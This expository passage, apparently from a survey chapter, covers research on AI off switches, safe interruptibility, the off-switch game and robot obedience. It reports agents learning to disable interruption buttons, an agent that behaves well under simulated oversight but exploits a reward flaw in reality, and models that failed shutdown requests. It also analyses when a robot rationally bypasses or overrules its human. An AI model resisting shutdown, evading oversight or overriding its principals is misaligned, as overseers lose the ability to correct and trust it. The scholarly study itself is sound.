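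In the two-state environment, Q-learning values state 2 by its best action, which is worth 2. In state 1 it estimates a at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent prefers a with or without interruptions. Sarsa values state 2 by the actions the agent actually takes there. As θ approaches 1, the agent almost always takes b in state 2, which earns no immediate reward and can be worth at most 1 in total. Sarsa's estimate for a in state 1 then falls to 1.5 or less, compared with 1.8 for always taking b, so the agent learns to avoid state 2.

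Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Their proofs assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and an agent that never entirely stops exploring. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, differs from Sarsa only in updating its estimates with an action that the base policy might have chosen, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. Safe-Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

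### A universal agent

Q-learning needs to visit the same states repeatedly, which real environments often don't allow. Orseau and Armstrong therefore looked for a safely interruptible agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program can describe. The best-known candidate, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, weights all such programs by a prior probability, but it was unsuitable because it doesn't always end up acting optimally, even without interruptions.

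They instead chose an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter had defined in 2011 for deterministic environments. It goes through a fixed list of all possible environments, finds the first that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that one. It sometimes explores by acting at random for a while. An interruption can't mislead this agent about its environment, because the agent still correctly observes the result of the action it took. But interruptions can cut short its exploration, and it needs long uninterrupted stretches to rule out wrong environments.

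In the original design, the agent starts to explore with probability 1/t at time t. The button would then have needed a bound of 1 − 1/log(log t), which Orseau and Armstrong considered too slow. They made the agent explore more often, with a probability of roughly 1/√t, and proved that it is then safely interruptible in the weak sense with

θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

After a million steps, this bound is about 0.93, compared with 0.62 for the slower one.

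Orseau and Armstrong present the result as a counterexample to the worry, raised by Omohundro and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The result does show that great intelligence doesn't by itself lead to resistance. The agent plans as if it will be able to carry out its own plans, so it ignores any reward it would lose to future interruptions. But no computer could run this agent, and the theorem covers only deterministic environments in which an interruption is a change in the agent's policy.

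### The off-switch test in a gridworld

Orseau also helped create the first widely used test of the idea. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small environments, each a grid of cells, to test learning agents for different safety problems. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to cross a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per step. It must pass through a narrow corridor containing an interruption cell, which half the time stops the agent for the rest of the 100-step episode. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button elsewhere on the grid, but this makes its route longer.

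The direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12. An uninterrupted agent scores 42 on the direct route and 38 on the longer one. But on the direct route it has a 50 per cent chance of ending the episode with −100, which lowers its average score to −29. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore press the button. Leike and colleagues scored safety with a separate function, hidden from the agent, that counts the reward only in episodes without an interruption. By that measure, the direct route is better by 4 points.

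They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of a table, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. This result depended on which action Rainbow learned from during an interruption. The agent would propose "left", and the environment would replace this with "up", which kept the agent in the same cell. Rainbow had to learn from "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have learned that going left from that cell often fails, as if the cell itself were a trap.

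Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran a smaller version of the test with four algorithms and found that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether it disables the off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone and ordinary Sarsa disabled it, but an on-policy variant with the same update as Safe-Sarsa also mostly left it alone. The result depends on whether the algorithm values the next state by the action the agent would have chosen or by the one it was made to take.

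The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, is a policy-search method, meaning that it tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt found that the evolution strategy learned to disable the switch. They also proved that any method that directly maximises the total reward received will take interruptions into account.

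Ignoring interruptions can also be harmful. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a few points but makes most of its later moves random. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also doesn't learn to protect itself from damage.

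Langlois and Everitt built a third environment in which a supervisor checks an agent by simulating it. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor stops the agent, which loses 3 points. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable, even though it earned far less, because it makes the flaw obvious to the people in charge.

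In 2026, researchers tested language models on the off-switch gridworld. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) described the grid to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without saying that disabling the interruption was unsafe. With ordinary prompts, the model took the 12-step route over the button. It learned to take the direct route when it received a warning after each unsafe step and could revise its own instructions between rounds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as well as possible on the hidden safety measure, but only by accident. The model mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked into it. When it could no longer move, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

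Tests of shutdown behaviour have since become more realistic. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software tasks and found that seven recent models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the task set.

### Several learners at once

The 2016 definition covers a single agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that it fails when several agents learn at the same time. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which loses it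 a little reward but gets it to its destination faster. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

This can happen even if each car's algorithm is safely interruptible on its own. Bob never interrupts his car, but the car still learns from Adam's interruptions, which it treats as part of the traffic.

The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, which may never stop changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed a definition based on the learning process. Every agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, even as θ rises towards 1. The way an agent updates its estimates, given the current estimates, the state and the actions taken, must also not depend on θ.

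Q-learning agents meet this standard if each one sees what all the others do and learns the value of every combination of actions, but not if each sees only its own actions. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. The more reliably interruptions make the second agent choose 1, the less often the first earns a point for choosing 0, and it can't tell why because it doesn't see the second agent's actions.

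El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, and to have them all discard that step. Unlike deleting interrupted episodes in the earlier example, this doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones. In that example, whether the designers kept an episode depended on how the gamble turned out. Here, the interruption comes before the outcome of the step, and once the state and the actions are fixed, the outcome doesn't depend on the interruption.

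### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns the long run and does not limit how long the bias lasts. An agent could learn to avoid the button and keep doing so for a long time before it unlearns this. The theorem is therefore of little use to a designer who expects to need the button mostly early in training.

Orseau and Armstrong's approach also restricts what the agent can represent. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which proposes changing the agent's goal instead of its policy, objects that the approach only works if the states don't include the agent or the shutdown signals. A real off switch is part of the world and may work by cutting the power to a robot's motors. If the robot's picture of the world includes its motors and the wire that leads to them, it can plan around the fact that pressing the switch stops the motors, just as it would plan around a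 locked door. Rainbow avoided this problem in the gridworld only because the programmers controlled how it recorded an interruption.

Yudkowsky (2017) made a related criticism in *Interruptibility*, arguing that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an agent that works out in advance that someone might switch it off. This criticism applies to an agent that can reason about its own hardware, but it is not quite fair to the universal agent, which plans ahead and still leaves interruptions out of its plans. Yudkowsky added that an advanced agent that knew about the code making it interruptible would have no reason to keep that code.

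An agent ought to expect some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is switched off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to prepare, for instance by not starting a job that it can't safely leave half done. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't prepare, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this case might need a completely different solution.

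The agent may also behave badly after it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones that steer using a memory of recent events. When a pilot or safety system took over temporarily, the memory filled with the results of manoeuvres that the drone's own policy hadn't chosen, and the risk of a collision rose after the drone took back control. Their best redesign, which gives the drone information about the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74 per cent.

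Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the human has given the agent a correct reward function. They aim to stop interruptions from spoiling a well-specified task. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent still learns to maximise it. The agent will stop almost every time the human presses the button, but it doesn't learn from these interruptions that its goal is wrong.

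## The off-switch game and deference from uncertainty

In the Berkeley group's account, by contrast, an interruption is evidence that the machine was about to do something the human doesn't want, so a machine that serves her has a reason to leave the switch working.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives three principles for such machines, taken from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out unsure what they are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

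### A game in which only the human knows the reward

The group's general framework grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that someone's behaviour maximises. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. A robot that watches a woman fetch her morning coffee may conclude that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. The method also assumes that she makes the coffee as efficiently as she can, as if she were alone, whereas if she were teaching a robot, she would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

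Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with two players, a human and a robot. It starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. At every step both players observe the state of the world, choose their actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. The robot therefore tries to maximise a reward it can't see, and it can learn about that reward by watching the human.

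In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that under the best joint strategy she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be instructed to.

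The same paper shows that uncertainty about the reward affects what the robot does only if the robot can still learn about θ, as it can from a human with a working off switch. Once the robot can get no more evidence, its best policy is to act as if θ were equal to its average estimate. A robot that thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 1/3, with all values equally likely, behaves exactly like one that is sure θ is 1/6.

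### Three options for the robot

Hadfield-Menell said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that the group wrote the off-switch paper to bring the ideas of Soares and colleagues into the new framework. They also wanted to answer AI researchers who kept telling Russell that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off. When Filan asked whether the paper had persuaded these researchers, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really" and explained that they had mostly moved on to other subjects.

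In the off-switch game, the robot is considering a single action. The action's utility to the human is U. The robot doesn't know U but assigns a probability to each possible value, and it moves first.

| Robot's choice | If the human would let it go ahead | If the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without the human | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human's decision | U | 0 |

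"Acting" covers every way of bypassing the human, from disabling the switch to not asking her. Hadfield-Menell explained to Filan that the game lets the robot decide whether she gets a say because the group wanted to measure the incentive to accept oversight, and for that the robot needs an option without oversight.

The robot's payoff is the human's utility, so the game assumes that engineers have already built a machine that aims to serve her. It also assumes that she can't write her utility function down correctly, because otherwise she could just give it to the robot.

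Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) × U] on average, acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the gain over the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

The robot does better to wait if Δ is positive, and to act on its own or switch itself off if Δ is negative.

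### Why waiting is never worse with a rational human

Suppose that the human knows U and chooses rationally. She lets the action go ahead if U is zero or more, and presses the switch if U is negative. Russell (2017) argued in workshop slides that she will switch the robot off only if that leads to a better outcome by her own true objective, so it is in the robot's interest to let her. She stops only actions that the robot would not have chosen if it had known what she knows. Otherwise, the robot does what it would have done anyway.

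This is the strongest case for objective uncertainty. The robot leaves the switch alone because doing so serves the same goal as everything else it does, so it doesn't need a penalty for resisting or a special reward for stopping. The argument holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by comparing waiting with each alternative. Waiting and acting have different results only when U is negative, because the human then presses the switch and prevents the loss that acting would cause. The advantage of waiting over acting is therefore the average loss it avoids, E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0). Waiting and switching off have different results only when U is positive, so the advantage of waiting over switching off is E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0). Neither advantage can be less than zero, and Δ is the smaller of the two.

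Δ is therefore never negative. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both advantages are above zero and waiting is strictly best. Such a robot has a reason to keep its switch working and a reason not to switch itself off.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the result by saying that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". This is a little too strong. A robot that is sure U lies somewhere between 10 and 90 is uncertain about the objective, but it gains nothing by waiting, because a rational human would never stop it. To gain from waiting, it has to think the action might be worse than doing nothing. Outside this game, a machine can also have other incentives to allow shutdown, such as a large fixed payoff for shutting down.

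The theorem covers only the three options in the table, so the robot can't talk the human into approving its plan or build a subagent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left it to future work to analyze the robot's incentive to manipulate her, though they expected their model to give it no reason to mislead her.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from *Human Compatible*. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman, Alice. Rob believes that the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60.

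If Rob books without asking, the expected utility is the midpoint of that range, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and in that case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. Δ also equals the expected loss that asking avoids, since there is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel is bad for Alice, with an average loss of 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

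Neth then makes Rob more confident. If Rob's belief about U is uniform from −10 to 90, there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but Δ falls to 0.5. In general, if the belief is uniform from −a to b and its average is positive, Δ is a²/(2(a + b)). Cutting the worst case from −40 to −10 while keeping the range equally wide divides Δ by sixteen.

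The game has no penalty for waiting. If Alice lost 1 whenever Rob interrupted her, Rob would still ask in the first case, but in the second it would book the hotel without asking. The theorem guarantees that the incentive to wait is not negative, but it can be smaller than the loss from a minor inconvenience.

### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information has a value of zero or more. Neth attributes a version of it to I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose one of several acts now, or can first find out which of several possibilities E is true. Then

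Σ P(E) × max E[utility of act | E] ≥ max E[utility of act],

where both maximums are over the available acts. The left side is the expected utility of finding out first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. Whatever the agent would have chosen now is still available after it finds out, so finding out can't make it worse off on average. In the off-switch game, the human's decision tells the robot whether U is positive or negative.

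Neth notes that the analogy is imperfect, because an agent that learns Alice's opinion can still ignore it, while a robot that defers to her has given up that choice. This makes no difference if Alice always answers correctly, since Rob would never want to overrule her. If she sometimes answers wrongly, Rob may want to hear her opinion without being bound by it.

Good's theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly on new evidence. Neth argues that real machines may not meet either condition. Designers might prefer a machine that gives special weight to the worst possible outcomes, as many people do, and such a machine sometimes refuses free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a machine has to approximate it. Neth cites a result that if an agent gives any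 probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. The result doesn't show how often such situations arise, but it defeats the claim that a machine will always defer.

### Why a random press gives no incentive

The robot's reason to wait depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. Suppose instead that a bolt of lightning might switch the robot off, and let p be the probability that it doesn't. The lightning has nothing to do with U, so waiting is worth

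p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0.

This value lies between E[U] and 0, so waiting is at best as good as the better of the other two options, and it is usually worse.

In the hotel example, Alice stops Rob 40 per cent of the time, and waiting for her is worth 18. If lightning stopped Rob equally often, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and booking at once, which is worth 10, would be better. Stopping is an improvement when Alice presses the switch, because Rob then expects that the hotel would have been worth −20 to her. A lightning strike leaves that estimate at 10.

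Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that Soares and colleagues in effect treated a human pressing the off switch like a lightning strike. In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function for normal work stays the same whatever the programmers do, so the agent learns nothing from a press about whether its work is good. Designers can then achieve at most indifference. The comparison is fair on this point, but it leaves out the main problem the compensating term was meant to solve, which is that the agent can, unlike with lightning, make a press more or less likely through threats or persuasion.

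In his slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell extends the reasoning about the coffee robot's fixed payoff for shutdown to any robot with a fixed reward. Either staying on or shutting down will usually be worth more, so the robot will either disable the switch or switch itself off. He concludes that for almost any reward function, such a robot is "either useless or dangerous". A designer includes an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want to use it, but a fixed reward forces her to decide in advance which outcome the robot should prefer. She can make the two rewards equal, but then the robot has no reason to protect the switch, as Armstrong had acknowledged about his own method.

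Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the two models differ mainly in what they assume about the machine's beliefs. The machine that Soares and colleagues describe can't learn anything more about its utility function, while the one in the off-switch game can. Which result applies to a future system depends on what that system still has to learn about its utility function.

### Toddlers and other unreliable humans

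A robot that serves someone has to allow for that person's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Giving the toddler an off switch would be reckless, because the car's task is clear and a toddler couldn't tell whether the car was doing it badly. The same argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, since the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

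To model mistakes, they use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how unreliable she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit her choice becomes a coin toss. In between, she is most likely to err when little is at stake. She makes the right choice 73 per cent of the time if U equals β, and 95 per cent of the time if U is three times β.

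They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem then gives the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction happens when the human overrides the robot's best guess. She either presses the switch when μ is positive and the best guess is to act, or lets the robot go ahead when μ is negative and the best guess is to switch off. The slope of π, written π′, is how fast the chance of her approval rises as U rises.

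The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution, by which the value of waiting, E[U × π(U)], equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so nothing is subtracted, and the term μE[π] is −|μ| times the probability that she lets the action go ahead.

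The term |μ| Pr(correction) is what the robot would lose on average if corrections came at random, and σ²E[π′] is what it gains because they depend on U instead. This gain is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's decisions depend more closely on U. For a noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, so it is small if she is very unreliable or if the robot can already predict her decision with near certainty.

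The table works out four cases with μ = 10.

| Robot's uncertainty, σ | Human's unreliability, β | Gain from informative corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.3 | 3.8 | −3.5 |

The very uncertain robot waits for either human. The more confident robot gains almost nothing by waiting for the perfect human, because it already expects her to approve, and it would lose 3.5 by waiting for the unreliable one. The car with the toddler is like the confident robot with the unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell concludes that the more mistakes a human makes, the more uncertain the robot has to be to keep deferring to her.

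If μ is 0, the robot has no preference between acting and switching off, so a random correction would not lower its expected utility. It waits for any noisily rational human, however unreliable she is. If μ and Δ are both negative, the robot switches itself off, because the human might approve something harmful. Waiting can be the best option only if E[π′] is positive, meaning that, on average, the human is more likely to approve an action the better it is for her.

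The exact formula requires a normally distributed belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that in many cases neither such a belief nor the model of human error is a natural assumption, and extends the game to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human behaviour.

Filan described the robot's behaviour as "calculated deference" and said it made him nervous. The robot weighs how much it would learn from a press of the off switch against how sure it already is, and it could get this wrong if it has misunderstood what he wants. He would have preferred a robot that stops when told to, even if it thinks stopping is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that the right policy depends on the situation. A self-driving car shouldn't wait for a decision from a passenger who hasn't been watching the road, because she would need time to work out what was happening and would probably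 choose worse than the car.

### A robot that is already certain

An ordinary agent with a fixed reward function is a special case of the game, in which the robot has no uncertainty about U. The averages in the definition of Δ then disappear, leaving

Δ = π(U) × U − max{U, 0}.

If U is positive, this equals −(1 − π(U)) × U, which is the utility lost when the human wrongly presses the switch. If U is negative, it equals π(U) × U, which is the utility lost when she wrongly lets the robot go ahead. Neither can be greater than zero, and each is zero only if she never makes that mistake.

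A robot that is certain of U therefore never gains by waiting. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, and she approves good bookings 95 per cent of the time. Asking is worth 9.5, so Rob books without asking. If she were perfectly reliable, asking and booking would both be worth 10, so Rob would have no reason to prefer either. Rob's certainty leads to the same problem as the coffee robot's, even though Rob's only goal is to serve Alice.

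Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could know the human's utility function exactly and still be uncertain of U, because she may know some fact about the world that it doesn't. The robot could then still learn from her decision, and it could still need an off switch to keep it from doing something she knows to be disastrous.

### How uncertain the robot should be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show why designers should not respond to these results by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that has no idea what the human wants cannot choose a good action to propose to her. She can stop it from doing harm, but it is of little use to her.

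"The Off-Switch Game" models a designer who is programming a robot for a customer she hasn't met. From market research, the designer knows how the utility function U varies across customers, and each customer can also give the robot a rough indication of their own U. The designer could make the robot more deferential by programming it to treat this indication as less reliable than it is. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Uncertainty beyond that level kept raising Δ, the robot's incentive to defer, but made the robot less valuable to the customer.

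Suppose Rob has to choose between two hotels, one worth 60 to Alice and the other −40. A hint points to the right one 80 per cent of the time, and Alice always answers correctly when asked. If Rob weighs the hint properly, it proposes the hinted hotel, and Alice gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average. Booking that hotel without asking would be worth 40 on average, so Δ, the gain from asking, is 8. If the designer makes Rob ignore the hint, Rob proposes a hotel at random, which raises Δ to 20 but lowers Alice's average to 30.

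Too little uncertainty is also harmful. If Rob treats the hint as infallible, Rob expects no benefit from asking Alice, so even a slight doubt about her reliability makes it book straight away. Alice then gets 40 when she could have had 48.

Ignoring the evidence loses more value when the robot has more options. If there are ten hotels and only one is good, a random proposal is worth 6 to Alice, compared with 48 if Rob uses the hint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. When they added actions, the designer had to give up more of the robot's value to reach a given level of Δ. They concluded that it will probably become harder to give machines an incentive to accept oversight as the machines' decisions become more complex.

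## When the human errs or knows less than the machine

The theorem that a robot never does worse by waiting assumes that the human knows the action's utility and always answers correctly. If the robot is already confident, even a few wrong answers are enough to end its deference. Neth shows this with the confident version of Rob, which believes that the hotel's utility to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. A good hotel is worth 45 to her on average and a bad one −5, so asking is worth

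0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, so Rob won't ask Alice even if she is right 98 times in 100. For the less confident Rob, whose belief runs from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so it asks as long as she errs less than about 31 per cent of the time.

Alice may well be right more than 98 per cent of the time, but Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a similar example exists with a more confident Rob. The 2016 guarantee therefore holds for every belief Rob could have only if the human never makes a mistake.

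### Five numbers that settle the robot's choice

Tobias Wängberg and colleagues proved in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that, whatever the robot believes and however the human errs, its best choice depends on only five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for her, meaning that its utility is zero or more
- G, the average gain if the action is good
- L, the average loss if the action is bad
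- r₊, the probability that she answers correctly if the action is good
- r₋, the probability that she answers correctly if the action is bad

Waiting is worth p × r₊ × G − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × L. It is better than acting alone if

(1 − p) × r₋ × L > p × (1 − r₊) × G.

The left side is the loss she prevents by refusing bad actions, and the right side is the benefit she gives up by refusing good ones. Waiting is better than switching off if the gain from the good actions she approves exceeds the loss from the bad ones. When r₊ and r₋ both equal 1, these conditions reduce to the 2016 theorem.

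A confident robot will still ask a human who approves too much, but not one who presses the switch too readily. The confident Rob asks Alice when 0.5 × r₋ > 40.5 × (1 − r₊). If Alice never refuses a good hotel, Rob asks her even if she catches only one bad hotel in ten. If she catches every bad hotel but refuses one good hotel in fifty, Rob books without asking. A safety device should be more tolerant of unnecessary refusals than of mistaken approvals, because the operators of a dangerous machine would normally want to press the switch when in doubt.

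Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. This choice doesn't change the five numbers, because with only two possible answers a mistake has the same result as sabotage. Their more serious objection is that the robot in that model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

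In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first sends the robot a message about what she likes. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her taste from these comparisons. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to the old one, or let her choose. She can't reliably tell similar risottos apart, so she sometimes picks the worse one. They proved that the robot must be uncertain about her taste to let her choose, but that uncertainty isn't sufficient, because her choice must also be worth more on average than the robot's own best guess.

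Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots using three methods that tracked uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though some of the methods were cruder than others. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build such robots from models that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulations illustrate their theorem but are not independent evidence for it, because they treat a robot with a single estimate as if it were certain.

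### Hearing an order and overruling it

Neth shows that Rob may act the same way whatever Alice answers if her answer isn't binding. If she errs 2 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth 39.7 to the confident Rob and only listening to her is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel even if she refused. The theorem about the value of information therefore gives a robot a reason to listen to people, but not always to obey them.

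*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a human at every step and decides whether to follow it. The reward depends on certain features of each action. The human knows how much each feature matters to her, but the robot has to infer this from her orders. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that does whatever it estimates she would like best. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward the second robot earns on average.

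Milli and colleagues proved that the autonomy advantage is never negative if the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the human's orders. They also proved that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to a woman and tea is worth 0, but she asks for tea by mistake one day in five. An obedient robot gives her an average value of 0.8 a day. A robot that has worked out her taste gives her 1 a day by bringing coffee even when she asks for tea.

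In the long run, such a robot follows an order only if the order is the best one. If the human is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more from its autonomy but takes longer to learn what she wants, because each order gives it less information.

These results depend on the robot having the right features in its model. Suppose now that the woman never makes a mistake and wants tea on cold days, which are one day in five. The robot hears the same mix of orders as before. If its model leaves out the weather, it may treat her requests for tea as mistakes and bring coffee every day. It then earns 0.8, while an obedient robot would earn 1.

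Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, and still did better than the obedient robot. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

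The paper also recommends a simpler way to infer preferences, in which the robot picks whichever preferences make the human's orders most probable and ignores any prior belief about what she wants. Such a robot has two properties that the theoretically optimal robot lacks. It obeys her first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would, and if she is noisily rational, its actions don't change when it misjudges how error-prone she is.

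As a further safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose policy mixing. At each step, the robot obeys blindly with some probability and otherwise follows its own estimate. The probability of blind obedience falls towards zero over time, so the robot eventually gains the full advantage of autonomy. In the simplest version, the robot obeys every order for a fixed "burn-in" period.

The robot can use this period to test its model. It takes each order separately, finds the preferences that best explain it, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. If the model has the right features, almost every order should pass. If too many fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot stays obedient. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, robots that ran this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when no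 features were missing.

The test wouldn't help the robot that ignores the weather, though. A liking for the drink explains any order for tea or coffee, so every order passes. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, later criticised policy mixing as a safeguard.

### When the machine has private information

A machine may have reason to bypass even a human who never makes a mistake, if it has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the 2016 assumptions that the human is rational and that both players want the same outcome, but each player now sees only part of the situation.

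In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code for the job, written for either version 1.0 (legacy) or version 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely. She knows only the operating system version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

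| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, the woman expects an average of −1 and refuses. On version 2.0, she expects 2 and approves. The average payoff is 1.

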